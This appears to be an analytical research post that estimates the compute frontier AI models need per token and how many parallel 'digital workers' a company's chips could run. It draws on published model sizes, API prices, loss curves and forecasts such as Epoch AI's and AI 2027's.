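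Even the lower figures consist mostly of repeated reading. In SemiAnalysis's coding work there were about 300 input tokens for every output token, and at least 90% of the input came from the cache. If the analysts' tasks were similar, the tokens break down as follows:

| Tokens in eight hours of work | Range |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 40 million to 1.3 billion |
| Reply, all tokens | 7 to 30 million |
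| Reply, tokens not already in the cache | at most 0.7 to 3 million |
| Reply, output tokens | 23,000 to 100,000 |

Only the tokens in the last two rows require the full F, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need at most about 1.4 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the day's work, plus attention. Counting all the tokens at F would give a figure ten times as high. The third row is close to the 0.8 to 8 million tokens that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* derived for GPT-5, though the two counts may treat cached tokens differently.

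The reply is better evidence than the original range because it comes from paid work, but that work was fairly easy to divide into parts and check. The commenter expected leadership and other work that depends on judgement and context to take many more tokens. Failed attempts also use tokens, so if a person accepts only half of an agent's results, each accepted result takes twice as many tokens as an attempt.

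### Whether long reasoning reduces the number of AI workers

In a report for the policy research group GovAI, Ord argues that a shift towards long reasoning would reduce the initial impact of each new model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the chips that trained a model can run millions of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach its level of ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, for the same total output. The first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, and governments and safety researchers could have time to study them before they had much effect on the economy.

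Ord compares the reasoning model with an equally able model that got its ability from pretraining, but that model would be larger and use more compute per token. Ruiloba Portilla, who did the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score, although the token counts given for one science test imply a factor of 14. Under the square-root rule, each of the smaller model's tokens takes 3.2 times less compute. The same chips would therefore run 4.5 to 8 times fewer copies of the smaller model than of the larger one, rather than 14 to 25 times fewer.

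Developers can also save long reasoning for the tasks that need it. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. If a tenth of all tasks took 100 times the usual compute and the rest took the usual amount, the average compute per task would rise about 11-fold. The number of workers would fall by a factor of 100 only on the hard tasks.

The main reply to Ord's argument is that developers can use long reasoning traces to train a model that needs shorter ones. They let the current model solve problems with long traces, keep the successful attempts, and train a new version to reach the same answers with fewer tokens. The new version can then use long traces on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. Ord describes this process too, using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. AlphaGo Zero searched through thousands of possible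 continuations before each move, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search would choose. After 40 days of training, the network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055. With search it reached 5,185, so training had captured much of the benefit of searching, but far from all of it.

Ord had not seen a company use the full cycle successfully on language models, and thought the cycle might soon stop producing gains. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that training can shorten traces. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Epoch AI also very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Other estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites a study in which the expected cost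 of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, but only 3.2 on the harder AIME 2024.

Epoch AI's figure also includes the effects of cheaper chips and smaller models, so the number of workers on a fixed stock of chips would grow more slowly. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that the trend may partly reflect benchmarks that overstate the ability of distilled models, and accepts that harder tasks often require more steps even when a model is well trained. Even if the cost of a task fell five- to tenfold a year, a 100-fold increase would take two to three years to reverse. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff is about three years, so long reasoning could limit the number of workers on the newest tasks for most of that time.

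## What the sizes of real models show

Overtraining, sparsity, data shortages and distillation all move F away from the square-root rule, but some raise F and others lower it. Their net effect has to be measured from models that developers have built. If a developer publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens, anyone can compare F with the rule's prediction of 2·√(C/120). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish these figures for their leading models, so the best evidence comes from older models and open ones.

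### Models with published sizes

In the table, training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, so it covers pretraining only. The last column is the model's actual F divided by the rule's prediction.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Actual F ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.4 |
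| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 0.22 |
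| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 0.17 |

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) provides a rough check on the last row. It reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, which was around half of what GPT-3 took. That puts DeepSeek's training run at about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

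The last column depends only on the ratio of training tokens to parameters, because C is 6ND and dividing 2N by 2·√(C/120) leaves √(20N/D). A low value can therefore mean that the developer overtrained the model, made it sparse, or both.

Twenty tokens per parameter is too low a baseline for a sparse model. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 5.8 times less compute per token than the rule predicts. Using Nesov's figures, a factor of 1.4 comes from Meta's finding that the best ratio for dense models is about 40 rather than 20, a factor of 2.4 comes from sparsity, and only the remaining 1.7 comes from overtraining. The formula of Abnar and colleagues gives a smaller effect of sparsity at 10²¹ FLOP, which would make sparsity a factor of 1.4 and overtraining 2.8.

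Llama 3.1 405B is the only recent model close to the rule. Meta chose its size by running scaling experiments with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, which showed that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.47, close to the square root. Meta extrapolated this result to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, got 402 billion parameters, and built a model with 405 billion. This doesn't show that 405 billion was the best size, because nobody trained a smaller or larger model with the same budget.

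### Exponents between pairs of models

Any two models give a runtime exponent, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their F divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their training compute:

| From | To | Growth in training compute | Growth in F | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Chinchilla | 1.9 times | 0.40 times | −1.47 |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 120 times | 2.3 times | 0.18 |
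| Chinchilla | Llama 3.1 405B | 64 times | 5.8 times | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | 53 times | 51 times | 0.99 |
| Chinchilla | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 times | 0.53 times | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.0 times | 1.3 times | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.12 |

The exponent is 0.99 for the Llama 3 models because Meta trained them all on roughly the same 15 trillion tokens, so training compute could grow only with the number of parameters. The negative exponents come from changes in method. Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, developers learned that their models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepSeek-V3 took 5.6 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla but has about half as many active parameters because of its sparse design.

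Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B are the fairest comparison, because both are dense and both developers were aiming for the lowest loss they could reach with their training compute. The exponent between them is 0.42 instead of 0.5 because the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in Meta's experiments was about twice the one in DeepMind's. If that difference comes from the training text or the design of the models, the ratio will not keep rising with compute, and the exponent for later models could be closer to 0.5. If the ratio does rise with compute, as in the Farseer law, 0.42 may be the better guide.

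Using all ten models still leaves the exponent uncertain. A straight line through their logarithms has a slope of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative exponent to about 0.8. The slope also depends heavily on which models are included. It is 0.56 without GPT-3 and 0.07 without Llama 3 8B.

The published models also used far less training compute than the amounts that matter for takeoff. Llama 3.1 405B still has the largest training run in the table, and Nesov's estimate for the largest runs of 2026 is 34 times as high. Most of the newer open models come from Chinese developers with much less training compute. These models have between 22 and 49 billion active parameters, a narrow range that also includes Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, with 35 billion. The published models therefore provide little evidence about how a company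 with 100 times as much compute would choose a model's size.

### Estimating a closed model's size from its price and speed

For closed models, outsiders usually start from what the developer charges and how fast the model writes. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, so if the price covers only the arithmetic and a fixed markup:

> **active parameters ≈ (price per token ÷ markup) × (FLOP a chip performs per dollar) ÷ 2**

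Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found a positive relationship between parameter count and the price of input tokens among models of known size. But a size estimated from price can be far off. The hosting company DeepInfra charged $0.40 per million input tokens for Qwen3 Coder, which has 35 billion active parameters. Processing a million tokens takes 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ useful 8-bit operations per second would need 70 seconds, which costs about 4 cents at $2 an hour. The price was about ten times the cost of the arithmetic, so someone who assumed the two were equal would overestimate the model's size by the same factor.

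The markup is probably harder to guess for a closed model, because no other company can offer the same model for less. Willison (2026), who tracks model prices, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens. With the H100 figures above, that price would imply:

| Assumption about the price | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| No profit and no idle chips | 7.2 trillion |
| 70% of the price is profit | 2.2 trillion |
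| Price is ten times the arithmetic cost, as for Qwen3 Coder | 720 billion |

A newer chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar would double all three. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as OpenAI's model. Both companies had charged $10 for the previous model and cut the price by 20%. The matching prices look more like a result of competition than of the two models happening to be the same size. OpenAI also cut its price for cached input by 60%, so the direction and size of a price change can depend on which price a forecaster looks at.

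Speed is informative because a larger model takes longer to read from memory. But the operator can trade speed against cost by changing how many users it serves together. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows how much this matters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, one rack of GB200 chips working at its theoretical limits gives:

| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
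|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 670,000 |

Each token costs a sixth as much with the larger group, even though the model and chips are the same. Guessing several tokens ahead, using lower precision and using faster memory also raise speed. An outsider who did not know about these choices would think the faster service was running a smaller model.

### Whether the largest models shrank and then grew

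In December 2024, Epoch AI argued that leading models had become about ten times smaller since GPT-4. Model size had grown from 117 million parameters for GPT-1 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that growth had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then. Instead, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

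Epoch AI estimated the sizes of the closed models from their prices and speeds. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and generated at most about 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150. Epoch AI calculated the possible speeds and costs of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Epoch AI warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, so Epoch AI estimated that it was larger.

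Epoch AI also cited the open models of the time. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. A tenfold reduction in size was therefore technically possible, whatever the exact sizes of the closed models. The reduction came largely from one-time changes, and Epoch AI did not expect it to continue. It gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

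Its later range for GPT-5, 50 to 300 billion active parameters, does not test that forecast, because the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 counts total parameters. At a sparsity ratio of 8, GPT-5 would have 400 billion to 2.4 trillion total parameters, so it could be smaller or larger than GPT-4. The range is also too wide to give a useful estimate of the exponent. Even if outsiders knew that GPT-5 had taken exactly 100 times as much training compute as an earlier model of known size, the sixfold range would leave the exponent uncertain by 0.39.

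By 2026, several observers thought the largest models had grown again, partly because Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos Preview when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5. Some took this to mean that Mythos Preview was about five times larger. Others replied that Anthropic had few rivals at that level and too few chips, so it could charge more than its costs alone would require. The later prices of $10 for Fable 5 and $8 for Fable 5.2 suggest that at least some of these prices reflected the market as well as model size.

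Another approach estimates model sizes without using prices. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, tested models on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, on the theory that a model can store only so many facts per parameter. Li fitted the scores of 89 open models to their sizes, then used the fit to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates were 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, a 13-fold increase.

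Two critics then reran the analysis and found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which helped small models that guessed a lot, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li accepted the criticism and published the results of 12 versions of the method, in which estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably measure closed models. The method also tracks total parameters much better than active ones, so even a precise result would leave F unknown.

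None of the figures in this table comes from the developer:

| Closed model | Estimated parameters | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Total | Outside estimate used by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion | Total | Price and speed |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 720 billion | Total | Knowledge of facts, before corrections |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 400 billion | Total | Price and speed |
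| GPT-5 (2025) | 50 to 300 billion | Active | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 1.5 to 10.4 trillion | Total | Knowledge of facts, several versions |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 trillion | Active | Nesov's estimate from power and chips |

Models likely shrank after GPT-4 and later grew again. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.5 is more than twice the highest for GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the largest models are now much bigger than GPT-4 was, because the corrected estimate for GPT-5.5 is slightly below 1.8 trillion parameters and the original estimate is five times higher.

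### What the record of pretraining loss reveals

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the loss of its base models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use loss as a common measure when they agree on safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the right token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

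OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. For steady growth in training compute, the Chinchilla law instead predicts that the yearly falls should get smaller, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor E.

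One explanation is that OpenAI suddenly trained much larger models. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the public record supports this. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and caught up on compute through several larger runs. The steep part of the curve would then be a temporary recovery, and larger models would explain only part of it.

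The Chinchilla law can give a rough idea of how much larger they would have to be. With the corrected exponents, the loss above E falls as C^−0.18. OpenAI has not published E for its code, so the table tries three values for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 and supposes that extra compute did all the work:

| Assumed E | Growth in training compute | Growth in F under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
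| 0.3 | 4.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 6.4 times |

If OpenAI instead achieved the whole fall with better data and algorithms, F need not have grown at all. Smaller experiments suggest that both can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At the largest budget, newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes 3.7-fold. They measured benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different text. Magic's result is more extreme. If two models can match each other when one took 50 times as much compute to train, we can infer very little about training compute from a loss value alone, and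 even less about size.

The flat part of the curve is equally ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except that the larger GPT-4.5 did better. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. But loss would also have stayed flat if OpenAI had used better methods and more text to make its models smaller without making them worse at prediction, as Epoch AI argued it had. A constant loss is therefore compatible with a large fall in F.

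Some of the flatness may also be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. At GPT-4's level, that is a rise of 0.10, which is larger than the three-year fall of 0.07 in the first of METR's lines. Ord also suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible because OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of unseen text.

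### What developers would have to publish

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That would show whether the steep fall in loss in 2026 came from larger runs or from getting more out of each FLOP. It would not give the runtime exponent, because a run of a given size can produce a large model or a small one. Anthropic's loss curve doesn't give the exponent either, and it also plots loss over time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling law, published that curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

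Published data don't support a stable exponent. To find one, outsiders would need the active parameters and total training compute of at least three or four generations of one company's largest models. They would also need to know each model's sparsity ratio, its number of unique training tokens, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, and whether the model was distilled from a larger one. Without these details, a change in design could look like a trend, as it does between Chinchilla and DeepSeek-V3.

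A company could do this without revealing how large its models are. The exponent depends only on ratios, so the company could just say, for example, that a new model took 100 times as much training compute as an older one and takes eight times as much compute per token. The figures could be fairly rough, because over a 100-fold increase in training compute, a 26% error in the growth of F changes the exponent by only 0.05.

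## How much projected worker counts depend on the rule

The published sizes of models do not determine the runtime exponent, so a forecaster needs to know how much a wrong value would affect the forecast. That depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and how many workers the job needs.

### From the exponent to the number of workers

Suppose training compute grows by a factor G, the compute for running models by a factor K, and the tokens needed for a unit of work by a factor T. With utilisation unchanged, the accounting that turns chips into workers gives:

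> **growth in workers = K ÷ (G^a × T)**

If the compute for running models grows in step with training compute, K equals G and the formula becomes:

> **growth in workers = G^(1−a) ÷ T**

For a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, the results are:

| Runtime exponent (a) | Growth in F | Growth in workers, same tokens per task | Growth in workers, ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 times | 630 times | 63 times |
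| 0.5 | 100 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 630 times | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times | none | 10 times fewer |

Over the full 10,000-fold increase in training compute, exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 give worker counts that differ by a factor of 40. The gap is smaller for shorter extrapolations, falling to a factor of 6.3 over a 100-fold increase and 1.7 over a fourfold increase. An error in tokens per task changes the count by the same factor whether the forecast covers one year or ten. A tenfold rise in tokens per task lowers the count as much as adding 0.25 to the exponent does over the full 10,000-fold increase.

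The assumption that K equals G has some support. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If training compute grew fivefold a year and the compute for running models only fourfold, the compute for running models would grow about 2,800-fold in the time training compute grew 10,000-fold. Every count in the table would then be lower by a factor of 3.6.

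At those rates the 10,000-fold increase would take about six years, and the rates may not last that long. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total. This would delay the scale-up, but the ratios in the table would stay the same as long as growth in compute for training and for running models slowed together.

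### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million digital workers on the tasks its models could already do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI started from press reports implying that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips. It assumed that 44% of this, or about 480,000 H100 equivalents, went to running models. With low utilisation, these chips would perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, they could process 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

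A second estimate started from ChatGPT's traffic, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming an average of 4,000 tokens per message and adding a quarter for outside developers who pay to use the models gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month with its own models in July 2025.

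The last step divides 19 trillion by the tokens in a day's work:

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The range for tokens per workday spans a factor of 33, compared with 6 for FLOP per token, so tokens per workday matter more for a count of today's workers. If both ranges are equally trustworthy and independent, tokens per workday account for about four fifths of the combined variance on a logarithmic scale. Estimating the count from traffic doesn't require FLOP per token, because that method counts tokens directly, but forecasting for future models does.

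The exponent matters more in longer forecasts. If it could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the projected worker count varies by a factor of 33 once training compute has grown about 6,000-fold. Until then, a forecaster would learn more from measuring how many tokens work takes than from refining the exponent.

Epoch AI contrasts its token-based result of 7 million workers with an older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times fewer, but its own numbers give a factor of 70.) Part of the gap arises because the brain-based figure assumes workers who never stop, while the token-based one assumes eight-hour days. Using eight-hour days for both raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to a factor of 20.

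The rest of the gap comes from how little arithmetic GPT-5 needs. Epoch AI's ranges imply that a day's work takes GPT-5 between 2.4 × 10¹⁶ and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for a brain working eight hours. This comparison favors GPT-5 because the token counts come from tasks it can already do. A model that could do everything a person can might need far more.

### The same estimate with newer compute figures

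Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This figure is converted from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed, using Nvidia's sales to guess which kinds of chips OpenAI had. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Neither figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

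About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models. Epoch AI projected that the company's computing power would roughly quadruple again in 2026. Putting these figures into the October 2025 estimate, with everything else unchanged, gives the table below. The last two rows are recalculations, not Epoch AI's own counts.

| Date | H100 equivalents running models | FLOP per day | Digital workers |
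|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, original estimate | 480,000 | 10²⁵ | 7 million |
| End of 2025, recalculated | 870,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 million |
| End of 2026, recalculated from a projection | 3.5 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | 50 million |

The last row assumes that OpenAI's models still cost as much per token as GPT-5 did. If training compute grew fourfold over the year, the square-root rule would double F and halve the count to 25 million. An exponent of 0.3 would give 33 million, and 0.7 would give 19 million. Over one year, the choice of exponent makes less difference to the count than the uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI has.

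The number of tokens a digital worker uses per workday is still the weakest input. Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens each per day. Figures from 2026 show how many tokens human employees use alongside their own work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. If a digital worker needed 1 million tokens a day, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could run 140 million workers, but if each needed 25 million, the chips could run only 5.5 million.

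These figures are a rough guide. Apple's figure is a spending limit, and all of them describe people who were still doing their jobs. If an engineer who uses 5 million tokens a day gets 50% more done, the AI is doing half a person's work, and a full digital worker would need 10 million tokens a day.

Longer prompts would also reduce the count. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could run 640 million workers with 8,000-token prompts, if each worker produces 2.7 million output tokens a day. With 128,000-token prompts, which are closer to what agents use, the same chips could run only 16 million.

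### Copies and speed in AI 2027

The compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, ends with a leading company using 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast's detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 gives lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. If human speed is ten words per second, as the forecast assumes, the first projection amounts to 50 million human-equivalent workers and the second to about 19 million.

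The number of copies is partly a choice, because the same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The forecast works this out for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind it expects in 2027:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, large groups of requests | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
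| One model spread over ten chips, small groups | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Running each copy 30 times faster reduces the total output by a factor of 15. A count of copies is therefore not very informative without their speed, and even the number of copies multiplied by their speed depends on whether the company prefers more copies or faster ones.

The forecast expects the largest training run of early 2027 to use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4's, and from that ratio it "naively" predicts roughly 10 trillion active parameters. It does not mention the square-root rule, but its starting point is close to the rule, because the original Chinchilla recipe would give 13 trillion parameters for that run.

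After that, the forecast stops following the rule. Total training compute doubles to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027, which under the rule would raise the model to 14 trillion parameters. The forecast instead cuts it to 2 trillion, on the grounds that distillation and rapid progress in algorithms will fit more ability into fewer parameters. Without this cut, the final worker count could be up to seven times lower. The evidence from distillation so far gives little support for shrinking a model fivefold while its hardest abilities improve, so most of the reduction would have to come from better algorithms. That progress depends on AI having already taken over AI research, which is what the scenario sets out to describe.

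The forecast's hardware assumptions have been more accurate. It projected that the leading company, with OpenAI as a stand-in, would average 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, its 2025 average was about 0.9 million. A fourfold increase during 2026 would give an average of 3.8 million for that year.

### Three exponents for the same year

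An online analysis used several methods to estimate how many AGIs could run initially. Three of them imply different exponents for how compute per token grows with training compute. One held the ratio of training compute to FLOP per token fixed, which makes the exponent 1. Another applied the Chinchilla result to a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, giving it 100 times the parameters, which makes the exponent 1/2. A third kept compute per token constant, which makes the exponent zero. The table gives the results for 2030, assuming each AGI runs at 13 tokens per second.

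| Cost per token | Exponent | Published count | Count from a common starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute | 1 | 7,800 | 520,000 |
| Rises as the square root | 0.5 | 20 million | 49 million |
| Stays flat | 0 | 6.1 billion | 4.7 billion |

The published counts differ for reasons besides the exponent. The first uses a ratio from GPT-3, the second includes every chip a leading company might own in 2030, and the third starts from estimates of ChatGPT's traffic. The last column removes these differences by starting every count from GPT-4, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training over 100 days and 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and scaling training compute up to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Changing only the exponent then changes the count by a factor of about 9,000.

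The analysis averaged its estimates to get 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. The first average comes almost entirely from the flat-cost method. Neither average means much, because the methods are inconsistent about how F grows.

The analysis describes an exponent of 1 as its least plausible assumption, but the exponent would be 1 if training data ran short and developers never repeated text.

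The argument that F will stay flat comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that better algorithms would cancel the growth in model size. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold, with physical compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of 100, the square-root rule alone would raise F 100-fold, and the 100-fold gain from algorithms would cancel that increase. If algorithms instead reduced F only by the square root of their gain in training, a factor of 10, F would rise tenfold. Aschenbrenner also noted that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, but prices are a poor guide to F.

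### When the count matters for AI research

Replacing the people who do AI research takes few digital workers. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. That number has since grown, and Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to go from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if the combined staff has doubled to 20,000, the 13 million digital workers of the end-2025 recalculation outnumber them 650 to one. If that projection is too high by a factor of 100, the remaining 130,000 digital workers would still outnumber the staff by more than six to one.

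The company also wouldn't need to give up its other uses of compute. If OpenAI reached 7 million H100 equivalents and used 6% of them to run AI researchers, as in AI 2027, it could run about 6 million workers like those in Epoch AI's estimate. If each worker took 100 times as much compute, it could run about 60,000.

Each additional researcher also adds less than the one before, because researchers get in each other's way and need chips for their experiments. In AI 2027, the company uses 35% of its compute for experiments at the end of 2027, about six times as much as it uses to run the researchers. The forecast keeps the researchers' share low because running more of them would leave too little compute for experiments. A company in that position could respond to a higher F by shifting some compute between experiments and running researchers.

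This helps explain why Davidson found that runtime compute was "rarely a bottleneck" to automation. Davidson's list of the seven inputs that most affect takeoff speed does not include the compute needed to run an AGI. The compute needed to train one ranks first, and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel ranks third.

Davidson makes an exception for AGI that takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, because there may then be too few copies to speed up research much. A cluster that performs 10²⁸ FLOP in four months runs at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. At Davidson's best guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per AGI, it could run 100,000 copies. That is not many more than the tens of thousands of people Davidson counts as working on software for leading models.

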